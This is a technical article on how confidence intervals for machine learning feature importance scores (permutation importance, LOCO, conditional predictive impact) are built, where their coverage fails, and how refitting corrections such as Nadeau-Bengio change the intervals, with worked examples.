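# Confidence intervals for feature importance scores, and how far their coverage has been tested

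## What importance scores estimate and what a confidence interval promises

A feature importance score measures how much a machine learning model, or the data behind it, depends on one of its inputs. Machine learning researchers call these inputs features, while statisticians tend to call them variables or covariates. A hospital that predicts a disease from forty blood markers may want to know which markers the prediction depends on, and a regulator may want to know how much a credit model relies on postcode. The coefficients of a linear regression are one measure of this dependence. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks have no single coefficient per feature, so analysts remove the information in one feature and measure how much worse the predictions become.

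Any such score is computed from finite data and would come out differently with other data. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval, which gives a lower and an upper number around the score with a stated level such as 95%. Much of the software still gives only the score. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) compared their R package *xplainfi* with eight other packages in R and Python and found intervals or tests in only three of the nine.

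### Loss and test data

A loss function turns a prediction and the true outcome into a penalty. Squared error, $(y-\hat y)^2$, is the common choice when the outcome is a number. Cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for what in fact happened, is common when the outcome is a class. Write $\hat f$ for a fitted model, $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the outcome. The expected loss of the model over the whole population, also called its risk, is

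$$R(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}\left[L(Y,\hat f(X))\right].$$

Analysts cannot observe the whole population, so they average the loss over a test set of rows from the same source that were not used in training. Using separate rows matters as much for importance as for accuracy, because a flexible model partly memorises its training rows, including their noise. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which features of pure noise looked important on the training rows. When data are too scarce for a separate test set, analysts can use cross-validation, in which they train on part of the rows, score the rest, and repeat with different rows held out.

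The choice of loss also determines which features can count as important. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the features. A feature that changes only the spread of the outcome around that average does not improve the best prediction, so its importance is zero even though it is related to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a perfect model, so a score of zero does not show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome.

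### Four ways of taking a feature away

Permutation importance (PFI), which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, leaves the model as it is and shuffles one column of the test set. Write $X_j$ for the feature in question, $X_{-j}$ for all the others and $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled column. Then

$$\text{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\left[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[L(Y,\hat f(X))\right].$$

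In an invented example, a courier's model predicts delivery time in minutes as four times the distance in kilometres plus two times the number of parcels. The test set has five deliveries, and the loss is squared error.

| Row | Distance | Parcels | True time | Prediction | Loss | Shuffled distance | New prediction | New loss | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 49 | 48 |
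| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 18 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean | | | | | 1.2 | | | 18.8 | 17.6 |

The permutation importance of distance is 18.8 − 1.2 = 17.6. The last column shows the loss difference for each row, and the score is the mean of these differences. Most intervals in use are computed from them.

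The score depends on the shuffle. If the distances go in reverse order (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), the mean loss rises to 126 and the importance to 124.8. Averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five distances, the new loss is 63.6 and the importance is 62.4. The score varies less between shuffles when there are more than five rows, but the variation never quite disappears.

Some researchers measure importance as a ratio instead of a difference. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the loss doubles. For the courier's model, the ratio is 63.6 / 1.2 = 53, while the difference on the same rows is 62.4. A confidence interval for one can't be used for the other.

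Shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the outcome, but also the links among the features. It can pair a height of two metres with a weight of four kilograms, and the score then depends partly on how the model behaves on people who cannot exist, a source of bias that returns with the intervals for population importance. Conditional importance keeps the formula above and changes the source of the new values: they come from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features,

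$$\tilde X_j\sim P(X_j\mid X_{-j}).$$

If the courier's long trips tend to carry more parcels, a delivery with three parcels receives a new distance typical of three-parcel deliveries. The score then measures what distance adds beyond the parcel count. But the analyst must first estimate the distribution of distance given parcel count.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) drops the column altogether and trains the model again without it. With $\hat f_{-j}$ for the retrained model,

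$$\text{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\left[L(Y,\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[L(Y,\hat f(X))\right].$$

LOCO therefore compares two models, and the smaller one can recover part of the missing feature's contribution from features that overlap with it. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest on a standard data set of 731 days of bicycle rentals, where PFI and LOCO agree on several of the six most important features but rank them differently. Even when no features overlap and the model is perfect, the two methods differ in scale. For a linear predictor with independent features and squared error, LOCO equals $\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of $X_j$. PFI equals twice that, because the true value and the shuffled value both vary.

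Shapley-based importance uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with features as the players and prediction accuracy as the payoff. To score a feature, the method adds it to every possible subset of the other features, records the gain each time, and takes a weighted average. This averaging makes features with overlapping information share the credit. SHAP applies the rule to single predictions and SAGE applies it to the overall loss.

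These definitions can give different results even when the population is known exactly. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the product of two independent features plus noise, $Y=ZW+\varepsilon$, and a third feature $Q$ is an imperfect copy of $Z$. When the features are standard normal and $Z$ and $Q$ have a correlation of 0.8, the population values under squared error are as follows.

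| Feature | Gain when used alone | LOCO | Shapley-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

No feature predicts anything by itself, because the sign of each one's effect depends on its partner. $Q$ adds nothing for an analyst who has $Z$, so its LOCO is zero, but it helps an analyst who has only $W$, so it gets Shapley credit. All of these columns are correct, but they measure different quantities. An interval around 0.11 for $Q$ could be an excellent interval for Shapley-based importance and still mislead a reader who wants to know whether to keep collecting $Q$.

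### Model, learner and population

After choosing a definition of importance, one must still choose what the score describes. Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets. Model importance describes one fixed, fitted model. Learner importance describes a training procedure, and is the average importance over the models that the procedure produces on fresh samples of a given size. Population importance describes the best possible predictor for the population, which under squared error is the true average outcome given the features. Other papers use different terms. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) refer to the data generating process (DGP) instead of the population. In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) call population importance intrinsic and importance to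 a fitted model extrinsic.

Molnar and colleagues show why the distinction matters with the example of a decision tree that never splits on a useful feature. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $Y=3X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, with independent features of variance 1. An analyst trains a small tree on 200 rows. In this sample every split falls on $X_1$, so shuffling $X_2$ changes no prediction and the model importance of $X_2$ is exactly 0. Suppose that 40% of trees trained on other samples of 200 rows do split on $X_2$, and that its permutation importance averages 1 in those trees. The learner importance of $X_2$ is then 0.4. The best possible predictor is $3X_1+X_2$, and its permutation importance for $X_2$ is 2 by the rule above.

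Which of the scores 0, 0.4 and 2 is right depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a deployed model uses a person's sex needs the kind of score that is 0 here. A scientist asking whether $X_2$ is related to the outcome needs the kind that is 2. Someone who wants to know what this kind of tree typically learns from 200 rows needs the 0.4, which changes with the number of rows. In practice, people tend to use whichever score their software makes easiest to compute. All nine packages that Burk and colleagues compared can score an already trained model, but only two fully support the refitting that learner importance requires.

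### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the study. An analyst with a single study has to estimate it. For a mean of independent values, the estimate is their standard deviation divided by the square root of how many there are. In the courier's table, the loss differences of the five rows, after averaging over all shuffles, are 80, 48, 32, 56 and 96. Their mean is the score, 62.4, and their standard deviation is 25.5, so the standard error is about 11.4.

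The most common interval is the score plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For a 95% interval, the multiple is 1.96 in large samples and 2.78 with only five rows, where the standard error is a rough estimate. That gives a range from 30.7 to 94.1. The 95% is called the interval's nominal level.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains its target $\theta$, written $\Pr(\text{lower}\le\theta\le\text{upper})$. If a 95% interval has 80% coverage, it undercovers and its user is overconfident. Coverage above the nominal level does less harm, since the interval is only wider than it needs to be.

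The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often intervals computed the same way would contain the true value over very many studies, provided that every assumption behind them is correct. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list as a common fallacy the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A computed interval such as 0.72 to 2.88 either contains it or does not.

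Coverage is defined only once we specify which quantity $\theta$ stands for. In six samples out of ten, the tree does not use $X_2$, so every loss difference is zero and an interval built from the test rows runs from 0 to 0. That interval is exactly right for the importance of $X_2$ to that tree, but it contains neither learner importance nor population importance, so over repeated samples its coverage of either one cannot exceed 40%. When Molnar and colleagues tested their own intervals by simulation, they took $\theta$ to be learner importance, counted how often the intervals contained it, and said explicitly that this was not coverage of the population value.

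Slips of this kind turn up in careful software. In the xplainfi tutorial, Burk and colleagues compute LOCO scores for four simulated features, with intervals from the Wilcoxon signed-rank procedure. All four scores fall below their intervals; for example, one score is 0.75 and its interval runs from 1.05 to 1.29. The Wilcoxon procedure gives an interval for the pseudomedian (the median of the averages of all pairs of loss differences). The printed scores look like plain medians, which are typically smaller when the differences are skewed to the right. If so, each score and its interval are correct, but they estimate different quantities.

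*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) lists four possible causes of undercoverage: biased estimates, standard errors that are too small, estimates that do not follow a normal distribution when the method assumes it, and standard errors that vary too much from sample to sample. Bias is the most dangerous because more data can make the undercoverage worse. Suppose that a normally distributed estimate has a fixed bias equal to one standard error. A 95% interval then has a coverage of 83%. With four times the data, the standard error halves but the bias stays the same, so the interval narrows around the wrong value and coverage falls to 48%. With sixteen times the data, coverage is 2%.

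For such cases, Morris and colleagues suggest a diagnostic called bias-eliminated coverage, which is how often the interval contains the average of the estimates instead of the true value. A fitted model's importance score, averaged over repeated training and test samples, equals learner importance, so bias-eliminated coverage measures how often the interval contains learner importance instead of population importance.

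### From the printed score to the population value

Molnar and colleagues draw the distance between an estimate and the population value as a chain of errors. Their chain has three links: bias, variance across fitted models, and the Monte Carlo error of computing an average from finite data. It helps to split the Monte Carlo error in two, since shuffling and test rows contribute separately and only shuffling is free to repeat. Let $\hat\phi$ be the printed permutation importance, $\bar\phi$ the score after endless shuffles of the same test rows, $\phi_{\hat f}$ the model importance, $\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\hat f}]$ the learner importance and $\psi$ the population importance. Then

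$$\hat\phi-\psi=\underbrace{(\hat\phi-\bar\phi)}_{\text{shuffling noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar\phi-\phi_{\hat f})}_{\text{test-set noise}}+\underbrace{(\phi_{\hat f}-\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\hat f}])}_{\text{training noise}}+\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\hat f}]-\psi)}_{\text{model bias}}.$$

Shuffling noise is the variation in loss when the same column is shuffled again with the same model and test rows. In the xplainfi tutorial, three shuffles of one feature gave losses of 6.50, 6.46 and 6.68. Averaging over more shuffles reduces this noise but requires a few more predictions. LOCO involves no shuffling, but its scores can still vary if the training procedure uses random starting values.

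An analyst can estimate test-set noise by scoring the same model on fresh test rows or, with less effort, from the spread of the loss differences within the existing test set. The variance from this noise is inversely proportional to the number of test rows. Molnar and colleagues warn that this can produce a false sense of confidence, because with enough test rows the interval becomes very narrow but still applies only to one fitted model.

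Measuring training noise requires training again on a fresh sample. Most analysts have only one data set and resample it instead, which understates the noise because the resampled training sets share rows, though a correction for the overlap exists. Training again on the same rows with a new random seed shows only part of the noise. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from the finite training sample, from optimisation error, which comes from chance in the training algorithm. Neither necessarily causes a noticeable difference in accuracy. Fisher and colleagues stress that two almost equally good models may rely on entirely different features. Training noise can also change a conclusion. Molnar and colleagues predicted the quality of 1,599 wines from eleven chemical measurements, and in a single random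 forest alcohol and sulphates looked almost equally important. When they averaged the scores over 15 refitted forests, alcohol was ahead, and the two features' intervals did not overlap.

Repeating the same procedure on the same amount of data doesn't reveal model bias, because each run reproduces it. Simulations can expose it because the population value is known. The xplainfi tutorial generates data from $y=2x_1+x_3+\varepsilon$. If the features have variance 1, the population permutation importance of $x_1$ is 8 and that of $x_3$ is 2. The fitted random forest scored them at 6.67 and 1.82, and a model from a separate refitting run gave between 6.4 and 6.6 for $x_1$, so the shortfall looks systematic. Scores tend to be too low because a model can hardly exploit more information than the data contain, but Molnar and colleagues prove that they can also be too high when the model's predictions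 vary more with the feature than the true function does.

Averaging the scores of many refitted models does not reduce this bias. Paillard and colleagues explain that each model is, on average, equally far from the best predictor, so the mean of their scores has the same bias. They recommend averaging the models' predictions first and scoring the combined model. For the usual convex losses, its expected loss cannot exceed the average expected loss of its members. Any bias the combined model still has remains in the score.

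For LOCO under squared error Zhao and Williamson give the size of the gap exactly. Let $f_0$ and $f_{0,-j}$ be the best possible predictors with and without the feature. For a given pair of fitted models, training noise and model bias together add up to

$$\text{LOCO}_j-\psi_j=\|\hat f_{-j}-f_{0,-j}\|^2-\|\hat f-f_0\|^2,$$

where the double bars denote the mean squared distance between two prediction functions. The errors of the two models cancel only if they are equally large. Suppose that the full model, which has more to learn, misses its ideal by 0.30 and the reduced model by 0.10. LOCO then comes out 0.20 too low. A feature with a true importance of 0.15 would receive a score of about −0.05, and a larger test set would only make the analyst surer of it.

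## Intervals for one fitted model

For one fixed model, the reported score differs from model importance only because of shuffling noise and test-set noise, not training noise or model bias. Intervals for model importance therefore take the least computation. But an interval that accounts only for shuffling noise is far too narrow, and even the standard formula gives intervals that are too narrow for some features.

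### More shuffles or more rows

In an invented example, an analyst shuffles one column of a 400-row test set ten times. For each row she averages the ten loss differences, which gives 400 numbers with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard error is 0.80/√400 = 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18.

She could also measure the spread between shuffles, each of which gives one score for the whole test set. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, their mean has a standard error of 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.093 to 0.107, which is eleven times narrower. This interval correctly describes where the score would settle if she kept shuffling the same 400 rows. But another 400 rows would typically move the score by 0.04, so the interval would cover the model importance only about 14% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles, coverage would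 drop to about 1%, because the interval would narrow around the score for these particular rows.

If the rows were independent of one another, the variance of the score would be

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shuffles}}}{nK},$$

where $n$ is the number of test rows, $K$ the number of shuffles, $\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}$ the variance between rows and $\sigma^2_{\text{shuffles}}$ the variance between shuffles for the same row. Only shuffling noise depends on $K$. In the example it contributes 0.00001 to the variance after ten shuffles, and test-set noise contributes 0.0016. Further shuffling is almost useless, and halving the wider interval would take 1,600 test rows.

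### The interval from per-row loss differences

Molnar and colleagues give the wider interval as a formula. Let $\Delta_i$ be the loss difference of test row $i$, averaged over the shuffles, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the mean of these values, which is the permutation importance. The interval is

$$\bar\Delta\pm t_{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is the multiple from the t-distribution, about 1.97 for 400 rows.

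The formula requires a loss that can be computed for each row, such as squared error, absolute error or cross-entropy. It doesn't work for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular measure for classifiers, because AUC is defined over pairs of rows. It is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, in which the model gives the positive case the higher score. The formula also doesn't work for $R^2$, which divides by the variance of the outcome across the whole test set. For such measures, an analyst can resample the test rows with replacement and recompute the score each time.

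The rows must also be independent of each other and of the training data. If the 400 rows are ten visits each by 40 patients, the effective sample size is closer to 40 than to 400, and the interval is too narrow. The mean of the loss differences must also be roughly normal, which takes more rows when a few very large errors dominate the loss.

It matters that the averaging over shuffles comes first, and an early proposal for such intervals left this step out. Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, replaces each value with a random draw from the same column, $K$ times per row, and gives two intervals. The "fixed-data" interval uses the spread of the $K$ average scores, so it measures only shuffling noise. The "random-variable" interval is for the importance over the whole data distribution, but it treats all $n\times K$ loss differences as independent draws. In the example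 above, that makes 4,000 differences from 400 rows. The standard error drops to 0.013 and the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.13, with coverage just under one half. Merrick states the underlying assumption, that recombining the same rows with the same replacement values works like sampling afresh, but does not test it in a simulation.

### Test rows that share values

The rows are still dependent after averaging within them, because the shuffled values come from the test set itself. Each row receives values from other rows, and its own value goes to other rows. A delivery with an extreme distance therefore affects the score in both ways, but the t-interval measures only the variation from receiving values.

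The courier's five deliveries show how much this can matter. For each row, the table gives the average loss difference when that row receives distances, and the average new loss across the test set when rows receive its distance.

| Row | Distance | As receiver | As donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 95.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 48 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 32 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 56 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 96 | 95.6 |

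The shortest and the longest trip have high values in both columns. According to the standard theory for averages over pairs of rows (U-statistics), the standard error should come from the sum of the two columns. The sums have a standard deviation of 55.0, so the standard error is 24.6 instead of 11.4, and the interval widens from (30.7, 94.1) to (−5.8, 130.6).

The interval also undercovers on test sets much larger than five rows. For a perfect linear model, a normally distributed feature that is independent of the others, and an outcome without noise, the permutation importance is $2\beta_j^2$ times the feature's variance in the test set. Its true standard error is exactly twice what the t-interval assumes, so a 95% interval has 67% coverage for any large number of rows. If noise contributes as much variance to the outcome as the feature does, coverage is 83%, and it approaches 95% as the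 feature gets weaker relative to the noise. The undercoverage therefore mainly affects strong features. It will rarely make a useless feature look important, but it can make the difference between two strong features look clearer than it is.

Molnar and colleagues did not test the coverage of this interval in their simulations. One way to correct the interval is to compute its standard error from both roles, as above. Another is to take each replacement value from a different row outside the test set. These extra rows can be unlabelled.

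### LOCO with a single split

LOCO involves no replacement values, so this difficulty doesn't arise. Lei and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), split the data once and train a model on one part. They train again on the same part without feature $j$, and then compute the excess error for each row in the other part:

$$\Delta_j=|Y-\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j})|-|Y-\hat f(X)|.$$

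Once training is over, both models are fixed, and the values of $\Delta_j$ for the held-out rows are independent draws from one distribution. This is true for any training algorithm and any distribution of the data. The target is the median of $\Delta_j$, given the training rows.

An interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The sign test counts how many differences lie above a candidate value, and the interval consists of the candidates that the test does not reject. With 400 held-out rows, it runs from the 180th to the 221st smallest difference and contains the median in at least 95% of samples. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (Rinaldo et al., 2016) defines both mean and median versions of LOCO and finds that inference for the median holds under weaker assumptions.

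However, the median can miss what an analyst cares about. If a genetic marker greatly improves predictions for 2% of patients and does nothing for the rest, the median loss difference is about zero, while the mean may be large. Recent work, such as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), tends to use the mean. Splitting the data also leaves fewer rows for training both models, though random forests and other ensembles allow versions without a split.

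The interval also describes only the two models fitted to this one training set. It is an interval for a kind of model importance, and the xplainfi tutorial shows how easily a user could mistake it for something else.

### The LOCO example in xplainfi

The LOCO scores that Burk and colleagues print below their own intervals come from 5,000 simulated rows. Feature $x_2$ has a 0.8 correlation with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ is pure noise. Burk and colleagues run LOCO with a random forest, squared error and the Wilcoxon signed-rank procedure. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate among the four features, raises the confidence level of each interval to 98.75%.

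| Feature | Coefficient | Printed score | Printed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0.753 | 1.051 to 1.286 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 to 0.0073 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.498 | 0.665 to 0.825 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0061 to 0.0100 |

The package's source code for *Williamson's Variable Importance Measure (WVIM)*, the class behind its LOCO function, computes the scores as medians of the loss differences, while the Wilcoxon interval is for the pseudomedian. The median and pseudomedian agree when the differences are symmetric around their centre, but under squared error the differences are not symmetric.

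A short calculation roughly reproduces the printed numbers for $x_3$. Suppose that $x_3$ is standard normal, that both models are perfect, and that the small noise in the outcome is negligible. Removing $x_3$ then raises the loss of a row by $x_3^2$, which has median 0.45 and mean 1. The pseudomedian is the median of the average of two independent such squares. That average follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the pseudomedian is 0.69. The printed score of 0.498 is close to the median, and the interval from 0.665 to 0.825 contains the pseudomedian. Most papers define the population LOCO as the mean, which lies above the whole interval. A reader who took the interval as one for that LOCO would conclude that the importance of $x_3$ is at most 0.83, when it is about 1.

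The mismatch is smaller with absolute error, which Lei and colleagues proposed, because large errors are not squared. mlr-org, the group that maintains xplainfi, repeats the analysis with absolute error in its online guide to inference, using 2,000 rows and a correlation of 0.7. Three of the four scores fall inside their intervals, but the score of $x_1$, 0.808, is just below its interval of 0.821 to 1.001. According to a warning in the source code, departing from the original combination of absolute error, median and a single split may invalidate the theoretical guarantees. The tutorial's example with squared error departs from that combination.

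A different problem is that the intervals for $x_2$ and $x_4$ both lie above zero, although neither feature has any effect. The p-value for $x_4$ is about $10^{-33}$. The Wilcoxon procedure is not the cause, because the intervals stay above zero when mlr-org replaces it with a mean and a t-test. They then run from 0.026 to 0.055 for $x_2$ and from 0.033 to 0.054 for $x_4$.

The likely cause is the second training run. At each split of a tree, ranger, the random forest program in these examples, chooses from a random subset of the features, whose default size is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. With four features the forest can choose between two at each split, but with three it must use the one it drew. So removing any column, even a useless one, gives the second forest a worse setting. The interval for $x_4$ may therefore correctly show that the forest with four columns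 predicts slightly better than the forest with three. This is not evidence that $x_4$ is related to the outcome, and a larger test set would only lower the p-value.

### Conditional predictive impact

A method that keeps one model avoids this problem. Watson and Wright (2021) propose one, the conditional predictive impact (CPI), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*. CPI measures conditional importance using knockoffs, an idea from Candès and colleagues. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff of height therefore has the same relation to weight as real height does, unlike shuffled height.

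The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on the training rows.
2. Generate a knockoff of every feature for the test rows.
3. For each test row, compute the loss with the real value of feature $j$ and again with its knockoff, and subtract. The model and the other features stay the same.
4. Average the differences, which gives the CPI, and test whether the mean is greater than zero.

If feature $j$ adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, its real value and the knockoff are interchangeable. Each row's loss difference is then as likely to be positive as negative, regardless of the model's quality. This symmetry justifies Fisher's permutation test, which Watson and Wright recommend alongside the t-test. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as large as the observed one. To get an interval,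 one subtracts a candidate value from all the differences before flipping the signs, and keeps the candidates that the test does not reject.

Watson and Wright make their tests one-sided, and the manual of their R package, *Conditional Predictive Impact*, lists only a lower limit. With the t-test, this limit is the CPI minus about 1.65 standard errors. In the xplainfi tutorial, $x_1$ has a CPI of 3.06 and a standard error of 0.10, so the limit is 2.89. On the same simulated data for which LOCO produced false alarms, the lower limits for $x_2$ and $x_4$ are both slightly below zero, as they should be.

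The coverage of CPI's intervals has been tested directly, unlike that of the plain t-interval for permutation importance. Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 rows and held out a third of each for testing. They varied the learner (a linear or logistic model, a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network), the shape of the relationship and the correlation between features. For numerical outcomes, coverage of the 95% intervals was between 94.7% and 95.6% in every setting, with both the t-test and Fisher's test, under both squared and absolute error. For binary outcomes with cross-entropy, it was between 94.7% and 95.3%.

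The exception was misclassification error, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. These are the coverages, in per cent, when the features were correlated.

| Learner | Linear data, t-test | Linear data, Fisher | Non-linear data, t-test | Non-linear data, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74 | 96 | 90 | 95 |
| Support vector machine | 90 | 95 | 93 | 95 |
| Random forest | 86 | 95 | 91 | 95 |
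| Neural network | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |

With this loss, each row's difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and for a weak feature nearly all of them are 0. If the knockoff turns 0.3% of predictions from right to wrong, 37% of test sets with 333 rows will contain no such row. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the cpi package returns a missing value. This probably explains much of the undercoverage, and it is a reason to avoid t-intervals for permutation importance under misclassification error too. The good results under the other losses carry over less easily to permutation importance. The formula is the same, but knockoff values do not come from other test rows, so Watson and Wright's simulations leave out the dependence that makes the plain interval too narrow.

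mlr-org's manual, *Package 'xplainfi'*, points out that the guarantee for CPI covers a single split and a loss defined for each row. With cross-validation the models share training rows, so the theory no longer applies exactly, although mlr-org reports that Watson and Wright's results depended little on this choice. The Wilcoxon procedure causes the same mismatch as with LOCO, but in the opposite direction, because the package prints the mean for CPI. For example, $x_3$ in the online guide has a score of 1.75 and an interval from 1.40 to 1.50.

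The width of the interval also does not reflect the choice of method for generating the replacement values. mlr-org computes the importance of $x_1$ on one data set with knockoffs and with an adversarial random forest, which learns the distribution of the features from the data and draws new values from it. The cpi package's knockoffs give 4.51 with a one-sided lower limit of 4.27, while the adversarial forest gives 3.99 with an interval from 3.85 to 4.13, and the two ranges do not overlap. If the features have variance 1, the conditional importance of $x_1$ to the best predictor is 4.08. A knockoff has the same relation to the other features as the original, but it need not be independent of the original once those features are known, so it can lie farther from the original on average and produce a larger loss. With either method, the true score is zero for a feature that adds nothing, which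 is all that a test requires. For a feature that does matter, the size of the score depends partly on the method.

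## Intervals from models refitted on overlapping data

An interval built from test rows leaves out training noise, and only training again on other rows can show how large that noise is.

In the published 2023 version of their paper on permutation importance, Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest to predict heart disease in 918 patients and computed conditional importance. A single forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram highly. The average over 15 refitted forests instead ranked sex and a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise just behind the two leading features. In both cases, the intervals of all but two features included zero.

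### Averaging over refits

Molnar and colleagues call the average score over refits the learner-PFI. The analyst trains $m$ models with the same procedure on different training sets. She computes the permutation importance $\hat\phi_d$ of each model on rows that this model did not see in training, and then averages:

$$\hat\phi=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\hat\phi_d .$$

The result estimates learner importance, and the interval around it is

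$$\hat\phi\pm t_{m-1}\sqrt{\hat V},$$

where the multiple $t_{m-1}$ is 2.14 for 15 refits. If every refit had fresh training and test rows, $\hat V$ would simply be $S^2/m$, where $S^2$ is the sample variance of the $m$ scores. In simulations with fresh data, this interval had 94% to 95% coverage.

The 15 training sets usually come from resampling one data set. Subsampling draws a fixed share of the rows without replacement, for example 63.2%, and leaves the rest for testing. The bootstrap draws as many rows as the data set has, but with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others, 36.8% on average, are left out and used for testing.

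In both cases the models learn from fewer distinct rows than the analyst has. With 1,000 rows and 63.2% subsampling, the target is the learner importance for training sets of 632 rows. This can differ from the learner importance at 1,000 rows when the procedure only picks up a feature with enough data.

### How much refits share

Two random subsamples of 632 rows from the same 1,000 share an average of 399 rows, and their test sets of 368 rows share an average of 135. An average of 233 rows used to test the first model are also used to train the second. If the 1,000 rows happen to exaggerate a feature's effect, all the refitted models will tend to exaggerate it too.

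The effect on the interval follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all refit scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of them has correlation $r$. Their mean then has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi)=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

More refits shrink the second term but not the first, which comes from the error that the scores share. The sample variance misses this shared error, because it measures the spread of the scores around their own mean, and a shared error moves the scores and the mean together. On average $S^2$ therefore equals only $\sigma^2(1-r)$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor that an analyst should apply to $S^2$:

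$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi)=\mathbb{E}[S^2]\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{r}{1-r}\right).$$

The usual formula $S^2/m$ is correct only if $r=0$.

### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

The value of $r$ cannot be determined from the refits. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio instead derive a value from a simplifying assumption. They study the prediction error of a learning algorithm, or the difference in error between two algorithms, but the same argument works for the loss differences used to compute an importance score.

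They assume that the loss on a test row depends on the row itself and on the size of the training set, but not on which rows are in the training set. Each refit's score is then an average of $n_2$ fixed numbers, one per test row. If these numbers have variance $V$ across rows, the score has variance $V/n_2$. Two random test sets out of $n=n_1+n_2$ rows share $n_2^2/n$ rows on average, which gives their scores a covariance of $V/n$. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

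$$r=\frac{V/n}{V/n_2}=\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{n_2}{n_1}.$$

The corrected variance is therefore

$$\hat V=\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2 .$$

For 15 refits that each use 63.2% of the rows for training, $1/m$ is 0.067 and $n_2/n_1$ is 0.582. Their sum is 9.7 times $1/m$, so the corrected interval is about 3.1 times as wide as the uncorrected one. If the 15 scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the uncorrected interval runs from 0.44 to 0.56 and the corrected one from 0.33 to 0.67.

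Burk and colleagues also mention a newer recommendation, from work on intervals for prediction error, to use 25 refits, each trained on 90% of the rows. With those settings $1/m$ is 0.040 and $n_2/n_1$ is 0.111, so the correction widens the interval by a factor of about 1.9. The target also moves closer to the learner importance for the full data set.

Even if the assumption holds, 95% intervals computed without the correction have coverage well below 95%. Coverage would be about 50% with 15 refits each trained on 63.2% of the data, and about 70% with 25 refits each trained on 90%.

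The assumption behind the correction is odd for this purpose because it effectively implies that there is no training noise. With very many refits, the corrected variance approaches $V/n$, the variance of one fixed model's mean loss difference on $n$ independent test rows. Training noise still enters through $S^2$, but only to the extent that it differs between refits. Molnar and colleagues call the correction rough and its assumption usually wrong.

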